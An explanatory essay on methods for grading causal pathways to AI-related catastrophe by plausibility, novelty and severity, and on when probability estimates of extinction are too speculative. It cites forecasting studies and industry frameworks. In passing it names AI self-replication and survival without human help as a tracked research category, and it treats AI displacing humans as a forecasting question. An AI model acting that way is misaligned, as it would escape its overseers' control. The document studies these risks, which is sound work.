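# Scoring Causal Pathways to Catastrophe by Plausibility, Novelty and Severity

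## What it means to score a causal pathway

Scoring a causal pathway helps analysts decide which imagined catastrophes deserve serious study. An analyst writes out, event by event, how a technology could lead to a disaster, then grades the chain on three criteria. Plausibility is how well the chain holds up against what people already know. Counterfactual novelty is how much the disaster depends on the technology, compared with a world that lacks it. Severity is how much harm the full chain would cause, including whether anyone could undo it. The grades are coarse, usually low, medium and high, or a number from 1 to 5. Analysts use the method mostly for events with no precedent, such as an AI system helping a small group start a pandemic, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

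The method is a group of related practices developed from older risk analysis tools. It has no agreed name or single founding text. The clearest published versions come from Meta and OpenAI, which look for outcomes that are plausible, severe and "net new".

### Risk as a list of triplets

Even specialists have struggled to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, set up a committee to define the term when the society was new. The committee gave up after four years, and its final report suggested that authors each define risk in their own way and explain what they mean.

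The definition most useful here is older than that talk. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, anyone who analyses a risk has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario then gets a row with three entries, a triplet, in which $s_i$ describes the scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. The risk is the whole list of rows:

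$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep probability and consequence separate rather than follow the common practice of defining risk as their product. Multiplying them makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, and few people would treat those two situations alike.

They also separated risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, in their example; crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. In a footnote they turned this into notation, and wrote a hazard as the same list with the probabilities missing:

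$$H = \{\langle s_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

An analyst who scores pathways works with something close to this shorter list. Each entry includes the scenario and the damage, but it has a plausibility grade instead of a probability, often because the analyst regards any figure for an unprecedented event as guesswork. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the result is closer to an annotated list of hazards than to a statement of risk. The novelty grade has no counterpart in their triplet. The analyst adds it because they usually want to know what one particular technology changes, which is a narrower question than how dangerous the world is.

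### A chain with five links

A causal pathway is an ordered chain of events, each helping to bring about the next, from a starting hazard to a harmful outcome. Here is one about nuclear weapons:

1. States connect AI to nuclear early warning, the sensors and command posts that exist to detect incoming missiles.
2. The system raises a false alarm.
3. The operators on duty believe it.
4. Leaders order a launch within minutes.
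5. The exchange escalates.

The nuclear chain is a decent first draft, but it is incomplete. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a safeguard could succeed or fail, and the final harm. The nuclear chain has a hazard and an order of events, and people act in it at two points. It omits the surrounding conditions, which presumably include missiles ready to launch at short notice and perhaps an existing crisis between the two states. It also omits safeguards, such as a second sensor of a different type or a rule that operators must wait for confirmation. "Escalates" is not yet a harm, so the analyst still has to specify how far the exchange goes and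 roughly how many people die.

The chain at least specifies a trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six AI catastrophes in the form hazard, event, consequence, and its geopolitical pathway is less specific. A race to develop AI raises tension between states and the tension ends in war, but under "event" Chin notes that almost anything could set it off. That may well be true of wars, but it leaves a critic no specific claim to dispute, whereas someone who knows how a warning centre runs can object to the false alarm in detail.

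A causal chain also hides feedback loops. In an escalation, each side's strikes provoke the other's, but a chain shows only a single line of events. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, makes the same criticism of the simpler cause-and-effect diagrams. They assume a linear sequence, so they represent feedback and competitive dynamics poorly.

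### Screening, ordinal scores and lack of knowledge

The purpose of grading such a chain is to screen candidate pathways for those that deserve further work, without estimating the total risk. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which considers how several interacting harms from AI could grow into a catastrophe, compares this attitude to NASA's. When NASA's staff consider how a space mission could fail, they look for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without trying to prove that any of them will occur. A pathway that passes the screen deserves some attention, but it has not been shown to be likely, let alone certain.

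The grades are ordinal scores, which means they only put things in order. The psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the classic account in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, with the hardness scale for minerals as an example. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original, so an analyst could replace 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 100 and lose no information. A grade of "high" therefore doesn't mean three times as much as "low", and the step from low to medium may be far bigger or smaller than the step from medium to high. Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should take means of ordinal scores, though he conceded that doing so often gave fruitful results.

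A probability has to meet stricter requirements than an ordinal score. The Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020) deliberately defines probability broadly enough for people who disagree about what it is, but still requires the measure to follow "the rules of probability calculus". If two links each have a probability of one half, and the second is conditional on the first event, an analyst can multiply them to get a quarter, but ordinal grades such as "medium" can't be multiplied this way. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) makes a similar distinction between qualitative assessments, which generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk, and quantitative analyses, which compute both the probability and the consequences of each failure mode.

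The reason for using adjectives is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance variation. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and studying the coin further will not help. But if nobody knows how often an AI warning system would mistake a harmless rocket launch for an attack, tests could narrow the answer. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge. Historical data are scarce, and outside researchers often have no access to the models' internals. Developers also train these systems on data instead of assembling them from parts they understand, so no one has a blueprint of the internal logic.

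An analyst might grade one link "medium" because good evidence supports that grade, and another "medium" because there is hardly any evidence. The two grades look identical, so readers can tell them apart only if the analyst explains them in writing.

### The seven steps

There is no official procedure, but the work comes down to roughly the following.

1. Fix the outcome. Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophic" loosely for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Bales sets the bar at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear exchange that destroyed several large cities and then stopped could meet the lower threshold and fall well short of the higher one, so the choice has to come before the grading.

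2. Write the candidate pathways link by link. An analyst can work forwards from a development such as AI in early warning, or backwards from the disaster, by asking repeatedly how it might occur. The level of detail should stay even across pathways. Koessler and Schuett point out that splitting a risk finely produces more risks, each with lower ratings, and five country-by-country versions of the nuclear chain would each look tamer than the one general version. The list will also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick met this objection by adding a last row, "other", for every scenario that nobody had thought of, and asking what probability it deserved. A scorer can keep such a row as a reminder but cannot grade it, because it has no links to examine.

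3. State the baseline, the world without the technology. Kaplan gives related advice for ordinary risk assessments, which is to begin with a clear description of the "as planned" scenario, the one in which everything goes right. A baseline is a different thing, since plenty can go wrong in it. For the nuclear chain it would be early warning with human operators and conventional software, and with whatever false alarms those already produce.

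4. Grade each pathway for plausibility, counterfactual novelty and severity, and write the reason next to each grade.

5. Combine the grades. The strictest rule is a gate: a pathway stays on the list only if it passes every criterion, so that a horrifying outcome with a broken link drops out. An analyst could instead add or average numerical grades, but then Stevens's warning applies.

6. Decide what to study next. Touzet and colleagues see the writing of scenarios partly as a way to choose which ones to quantify first, when time and money will not stretch to all of them. They do not think the work can stop there, because in their view scenarios without any estimate of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. On that view a screen is useful for settling a research agenda, and a government that had to choose between two costly safeguards would need more.

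7. Revise when evidence arrives. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, since an out-of-date assessment can miss important ones. If an exercise showed that operators nearly always wait for a second sensor before they report an attack, the analyst would have to go back to the third link of the nuclear chain, and to every grade that rested on it.

### The three criteria and the nuclear chain

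To grade plausibility, the analyst has to assess each link separately, and different people hold the relevant knowledge. The analyst has to ask whether any state would connect AI to early warning, and whether the software would only sort sensor data or also recommend a response. Engineers may be able to say what could produce a false alarm, but people who study how staff behave around automated systems would have to judge whether operators would believe it. The order to launch depends on who holds the authority and how many minutes they have. The analyst also needs an explanation of why the exchange would not stop after the first strike. If any one link could not happen, the pathway fails as written, though a different pathway may still lead to the same outcome.

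Some links are claims about the future. Bales notes that a threat model can either assess such claims or assume them, in which case its conclusions are conditional on the assumption. For example, an analyst could assume that states will connect AI to early warning. The grade would then describe how plausible the remaining four links are if states do so, and readers need to be told about the assumption.

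To grade novelty, the analyst compares the pathway with a baseline without AI. Radars and conventional software can also raise false alarms, and leaders can make hasty decisions without AI, so the analyst must identify what AI adds to the chain. It might produce more false alarms, make them more convincing, or leave fewer people able to question them. It might also reduce false alarms, in which case it could be safer than the baseline. The death toll does not affect the novelty grade, because a nuclear war would kill as many people whichever system raised the alarm.

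To grade severity, the analyst assumes that all five events have happened and asks how much harm results. Doubts about whether the operators would believe the alarm therefore count only towards plausibility. Severity depends on where the escalation stops and whether the societies involved could recover. Product-safety officials grade much smaller harms in the same way. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, ties the severity of a harm to the conditions in the particular scenario, and it mentions European guidelines that sort injuries into four categories by factors such as whether the victim can recover.

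### Related practices

Scoring pathways overlaps with several established techniques. Threat modelling means systematically examining particular mechanisms that could lead to harm. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and it can supply candidate pathways to score. In scenario analysis, as Koessler and Schuett describe it, an organisation develops several possible futures, often by combining a few driving forces, and then discusses the risks of each. A risk matrix is a grid of consequence against likelihood. The UK government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

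The borders between these terms are not firm. Touzet and colleagues tie threat modelling to cases with an adversary who intends harm, and Chin avoids the term for pathways that may not involve one. Bales uses it for any mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe. The nuclear chain, in which nobody wants the war that follows, is a threat model by Bales's definition but probably not by the narrower one.

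## When a probability estimate is too speculative to make

An analyst who gives a pathway a grade instead of a probability should be able to explain why. The usual explanation is that any number would be a guess. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A probability needs a defined event.
2. A useful probability needs past frequencies, a tested model, or forecasters with a relevant record.
3. Some pathways to catastrophe have none of these.
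4. A number without such support misleads decision-makers more than having no number does.

Anyone who accepts all four has to leave some pathways without a number. The last premise has the least evidence behind it.

### Defining the event

People have put numbers on quite different events under the name of existential risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI. Some claims concern human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a lesser catastrophe. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that some event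 exceeds a minimum severity. If $X$ is the severity and $x_{\min}$ is the threshold, that is

$$P(X \geq x_{\min})$$

An analyst who lowers the threshold from extinction to the collapse of civilisation will usually get a higher probability, even with no new evidence.

A precise definition can also fail to capture what matters. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too watered down to mean much for policy.

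The forecaster also has to specify what people will do about the danger. Beard and colleagues assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now, and suspect that this assumption overstates the future risk.

The premise is sound, but it applies mostly to loosely worded events, and an analyst can fix the wording. In the nuclear chain, for example, "escalates" can become "kills at least ten million people within a year".

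### Ten ways of getting a number

Beard and colleagues describe ten methods, including a few that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. They informally rate each method on its rigour (how well it uses the scarce evidence), how it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

| Method | What the analyst does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
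|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general premises, such as our likely place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Counts past events, or multiplies a few probabilities along a chain | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works back from a failure through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
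| Bayesian networks | Draws a similar diagram in which the parts can depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Applies climate, epidemic or astronomical models to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Gives a personal judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
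| Weighted aggregation | Gives some people's judgements more weight, for example for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | Trains experts, or lets them revise after reading others' reasons | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best for every purpose, and each rates low or worse on at least one criterion. Baum noticed that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that this trade-off exists but argued that researchers in the field could easily improve in both respects.

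The review only partly supports declining to give an estimate. Beard and colleagues think people need numbers to set priorities, and much of their criticism is of poor practice. They recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise their answers. But 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

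### Counts, models and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability estimate in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by personal judgement backed by a track record. They think all three fail for human extinction through AI. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which defends estimating, for example, the chance that people will land on Mars before 2050.

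Past cases help us estimate a probability when the new case resembles them. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that good enough for insurance. People have compared extinction through AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these comparisons helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

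The probability of a rare event is hard to estimate from past records, even when the comparison is a good one. Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year, a figure Beard and colleagues use as an example. The chance that a century of records contains no strike is $0.996^{100}$, or about 67%, and in that case an analyst who only counted strikes would put the risk at zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would help. Records of the very worst events are also limited by what researchers call the anthropic shadow, because nobody can have a record of a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence.

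A tested model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Models that depend on human conduct have done worse. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic by combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Fouchier used the same simple model for the same risk, but Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

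That leaves the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that it reveals little about rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports a probability below $\epsilon = 0.01$, so G gives even a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point.

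Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, F's average advantage is of order $\epsilon^2$. Scores vary by far more than that through luck, so telling F from G takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ questions, or about a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared error, it takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$, or about a trillion.

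These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and the total would fall to roughly a hundred thousand. That is still far more than any forecaster is likely to answer, so the argument still holds, though less strongly. Forecasters are also less accurate about the more distant future. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters, the people who did best in a large forecasting project run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, became much less accurate on questions more than a year ahead.

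There is a strong case that AI extinction, taken as a single event, lacks all three kinds of support. A pathway with several links usually has support for some links but not others. For example, researchers have studied near misses with nuclear weapons, which provide evidence about how often warning systems raise false alarms and how people respond. But no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there is no record of how such an exchange escalates. Often only one or two links lack support, and the analyst can say which.

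### What eight weeks of debate changed

Discussion should bring experts closer together if they disagree about AI mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this from April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

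Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (cognitive performance only) | 90% | 88% |
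| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end, and many participants did not credit the debate for their change of mind. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that more intelligent species, humans included, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

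The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's views. The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The researchers chose participants who disagreed with each other, so the gap does not measure the spread of expert opinion. An earlier, larger tournament by the same institute is a better guide. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert in that tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The smaller study does show that capable people can work on the same question for weeks and still give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of a hundred. It also shows that the size of the disagreement depends on the event, since the two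 groups nearly agreed when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms.

### Is a bad number worse than none?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that unsupported numbers do harm. In their account, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Officials who take a figure literally can make a different mistake by multiplying it by the harm. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. If nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, the calculation can justify almost any policy.

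They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which makes a high guess safer than a low one.

Some of the evidence from Beard and colleagues also supports the premise. Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions, for instance, still circulates widely among existential-risk researchers, although many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. But testing the premise would require comparing officials who saw a number with officials who saw only words, and nobody in this exchange does that.

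Describing likelihood in words instead of numbers can also mislead. Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She reproduces a survey in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to ordinary phrases about likelihood, and their answers varied widely. She also argues that a number is useful because people can see it change. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers disagreed about whether it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasting, but the question resolved within months and forecasters had fresh news every day, which makes it very different from estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.

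The premise is most convincing when a figure is reported without the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the larger tournament for doing so. Beard and colleagues recommend the approach of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which states how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are in the finding.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess is not a justification. This argument does not depend on whether numbers mislead. It applies to a ban on releasing AI models, but hardly at all to a research group choosing what to study. They say they have no objection to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private decisions.

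### The odds that a choice implies

People can act on a probability estimate without stating it. A foundation that funds work on engineered pandemics but turns down work on asteroids is judging partly by how likely each is. If it never states its estimates, nobody can point out errors in them. Hickman makes this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk and recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

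One of Hickman's own examples shows how stating numbers lets critics find errors. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent because the attack route alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found this error if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

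So the objection is a serious one, but a choice commits people to much less than a point estimate. Suppose a measure costs $c$ and would cut the probability $p$ of a catastrophe by a fraction $r$. If the catastrophe would kill $x$ people, and the funder is willing to pay $v$ to save one life, the measure is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{c}{r\,x\,v}$$

Suppose a catastrophe with probability $p$ would kill 10 million people, a measure would cut that probability by a tenth, and the funder would pay £1 million per life saved. The measure is worthwhile at a cost of £1 million if $p$ is above one in a million, and at a cost of £10 billion only if $p$ is above one in a hundred. A funder who buys the £1 million measure has implied only that $p$ is above one in a million, so two colleagues who privately put $p$ at 0.1% and 5% can both approve it.

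Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only when it affects a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Quantification matters most when two expensive safeguards compete for the same money, because the funder then needs to know which risk is larger.

### Ranges instead of points

Imprecise probability lets an analyst state only as much as the evidence supports. The analyst gives a lower probability $\underline{p}$ and an upper probability $\overline{p}$, and declines to choose between the values in between. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. (One mathematical theory of such bounds calls them Belief and Plausibility.)

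A single piece of evidence can also leave most of the question open. In an example from Beard and colleagues, the fact that humans adapt well to new environments might give 30% support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10% to our extinction, with the other 60% supporting neither. On that evidence alone, the probability of extinction would be somewhere between 10% and 70%.

Here is the nuclear chain with invented figures. Suppose each of the five links has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, given that the earlier ones have happened. Then

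$$\underline{p} = 0.1^5 = 0.00001, \qquad \overline{p} = 0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

The range runs from one in 100,000 to about 3%. If the exchange would kill 10 million people, the £1 million measure is worth buying anywhere in that range, but the £10 billion measure is worth buying only in the upper part, so the range does not settle whether to buy it. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges like this overstates the uncertainty, because it is less likely that all the links are at their extremes than that any one of them is.

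An analyst who reduces a wide range of probabilities to one number can mislead people unintentionally. Suppose someone thinks that one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred are equally good guesses. The middle guess is one in ten thousand, but the average is about one in 300 because the highest guess is so much larger than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that common scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, though the middle guess may be closer to what we mean by their true belief.

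The ends of a range need support too, and the 0.1 and 0.5 in the example had none. If nobody knows anything about a link, the justified range is 0 to 1.

### Hard to estimate or too speculative to estimate

That limit suggests a practical test.

1. Define the event so that people who disagree about its odds would agree on what counts as its happening. If that is impossible, rewrite the pathway first.
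2. For each link, write down what a number would rest on: a count of similar cases, a model that has worked on cases other than the ones used to build it, or forecasters with a record on similar questions over similar periods.
3. Give each supported link a range that reflects its support. Give the others 0 to 1.
4. Work out the range for the whole pathway and compare it with the threshold for the decision at hand. If the whole range falls on one side, the decision doesn't need a better estimate.
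5. If the threshold falls inside the range, ask what study could narrow it, and whether the results would arrive in time.

A probability estimate is too speculative to make if the decision depends on a causal link with no support and no one can describe a feasible study that would narrow the estimate's range. If the range is wide but someone can describe such a study, the probability is only hard to estimate. This judgment can differ between decisions about the same pathway, because a less burdensome precaution is worth taking at a lower probability than a more burdensome one.

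By this test, the influenza estimates look difficult to make but not too speculative, even though they differ by a factor of ten million. Laboratories can record their infections and safety failures, and better records would show which assumptions were wrong. The probability of extinction from AI by 2100 looks too speculative to give as a single figure in support of a costly restriction, at least on the 2023 evidence. The participants' best questions were expected to close very little of the gap between their estimates.

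The nuclear chain falls between the two. Exercises could show how often operators believe a false alarm, so an analyst might eventually put a defensible probability range on the links up to that point, and perhaps on the launch. There is no record from which to estimate how far the exchange would then escalate. The analyst can give the range for a launch, state that it doesn't cover escalation, and grade that last link in words.

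## Plausibility and how it differs from probability

Analysts who grade a link in words usually use "plausible", which can mean anything from "I can't rule it out" to "I half expect it". Grading how well a pathway stands up to the evidence is different from grading how probable it is. For example, nothing prevents a fair coin from landing heads ten times in a row, and nobody would call it implausible, but the probability is about one in a thousand.

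### Possible, plausible, credible and probable

Safety engineers have to distinguish these words when they decide how bad an accident to design for. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand define the worst-case scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely, and the worst credible scenario as the one with the highest consequence that an analyst finds plausible or reasonably believable. At a chemical depot, the worst case might be that every tank ruptures at once while the wind blows towards a school, and the worst credible case might be the loss of the largest tank. Because the definition of "credible" relies on the word "plausible", it only helps readers who already know what "plausible" means.

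AI developers use the same vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "a credible pathway to extreme harm" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) among the features of the risks that developers single out for special rules. No standard defines the four words, but an analyst can separate them by asking what would refute each claim.

| Word | What the analyst claims | What would defeat the claim |
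|---|---|---|
| Possible | No law of nature or logic forbids it | A contradiction, or a physical limit |
| Plausible | Every link survives the known evidence against it | Good evidence against one link |
| Credible | Competent reviewers would accept it as a basis for planning | A serious objection that the analyst can't answer |
| Probable | It is likely, preferably with a number attached | Data or a tested model that gives a low figure |

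Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed how risk analysts use the term. Most of the definitions they found treat plausibility as an expression of uncertainty, but none makes clear how it relates to the basic ingredients of risk. They conclude that a plausibility judgment mixes how likely something seems with the strength of the knowledge behind that impression. They want analysts to express the likelihood as an imprecise probability and to judge the strength of the knowledge separately.

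For example, engineers with decades of accident records might estimate the probability of one plausible pathway at between 1% and 2%. Another plausible pathway might rest on one expert's hunch, so its probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 50%. The next step is to decide on safeguards for the first pathway and to research the second.

In many screens, analysts can follow only half of this advice. They tend to grade in words when the only probability range they could defend is 0 to 1, so they cannot give a useful range, but they can still state how strong their knowledge is.

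### The tests that Meta and OpenAI use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, gives this test for plausibility: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, must also be what enables the harm. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* as one source of its criteria. Meta also requires an identifiable causal pathway, but adds that people must be able to describe and simulate threat scenarios along it.

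An implausible pathway can easily count as "identifiable". Suppose an AI model persuades most of a country's airline pilots to resign on the same day, medicines stop arriving, and thousands of patients die. This pathway qualifies because each event helps to bring about the next, AI enables the first one, and the harm is severe. Anyone who knows a pilot will doubt that this could happen, but the wording doesn't require the analyst to check with a pilot.

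Meta's extra condition is stricter because a simulation can count against a pathway. Researchers could have a model try to persuade volunteers to quit an imaginary job, and if it nearly always failed, the pilot scenario would lose its first step. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the earlier document, the company holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, then designs assessments to test for them. It keeps a separate group of outcomes that it thinks deserve investigation but can't yet measure rigorously.

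OpenAI does something similar through a separate criterion, "measurable", which requires tests that closely track the potential for the harm. In the April 2025 version, capabilities that didn't meet all the criteria could still become "Research Categories", including an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. But ease of measurement differs from plausibility, because a well-supported pathway can be hard to test, while the pilots' story would be fairly easy to test.

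A low bar makes sense for a first sift, when wrongly dropping a pathway may be a worse mistake than studying a weak one. But "plausible" in these documents doesn't imply that anyone has weighed the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses another phrase, "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", in its definition of systemic risk. "Material" is a stricter standard than "identifiable", since a risk can be easy to foresee and still too small to matter.

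### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn's CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) offers a way to record how much evidence supports a pathway. The die in the previous section comes from this brief. It has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden ones, and Lohn uses it to separate three questions about the next roll.

- How strong is the evidence for a star? The answer, 1/6, is the Belief in a star.
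- How much room does the evidence against a star leave? The answer, 4/6, is the Plausibility of a star.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and anyone who turned over the hidden sides would close it. Lohn writes the whole position as a triplet $[C, N, I]$: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to one, so the die is $[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]$. The other quantities follow from the triplet:

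$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I, \qquad p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Experts can therefore report the same probability from very different positions. Lohn illustrates this with 0.25, the probability of an existential catastrophe that the concerned group gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
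| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant. The outcome is still uncertain, like the roll of a die whose faces are all visible, but no research would change the 0.25. A policymaker who trusts this expert has no reason to wait for more studies. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence in either direction, and the probability is again 0.25 only because 0.001 is a quarter of 0.001 + 0.003. One decent study could move that figure nearly anywhere, so the policymaker should probably pay for the study, and perhaps for cheap precautions in the meantime.

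Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could even have had equal Belief in a catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anybody knows. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and their stated reasons suggest they disagreed about the case for catastrophe too.

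The main weakness is the formula for $p$, which ignores $I$. An expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, say [0.25, 0, 0.75], gets a probability of 1. Lohn suggests that someone with this triplet who says "25%" may be reporting Belief. That may be right, but other formulas are possible. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die, and almost exactly one half instead of 0.25 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. So whether the two experts in the table agree on the probability depends on how their triplets are converted.

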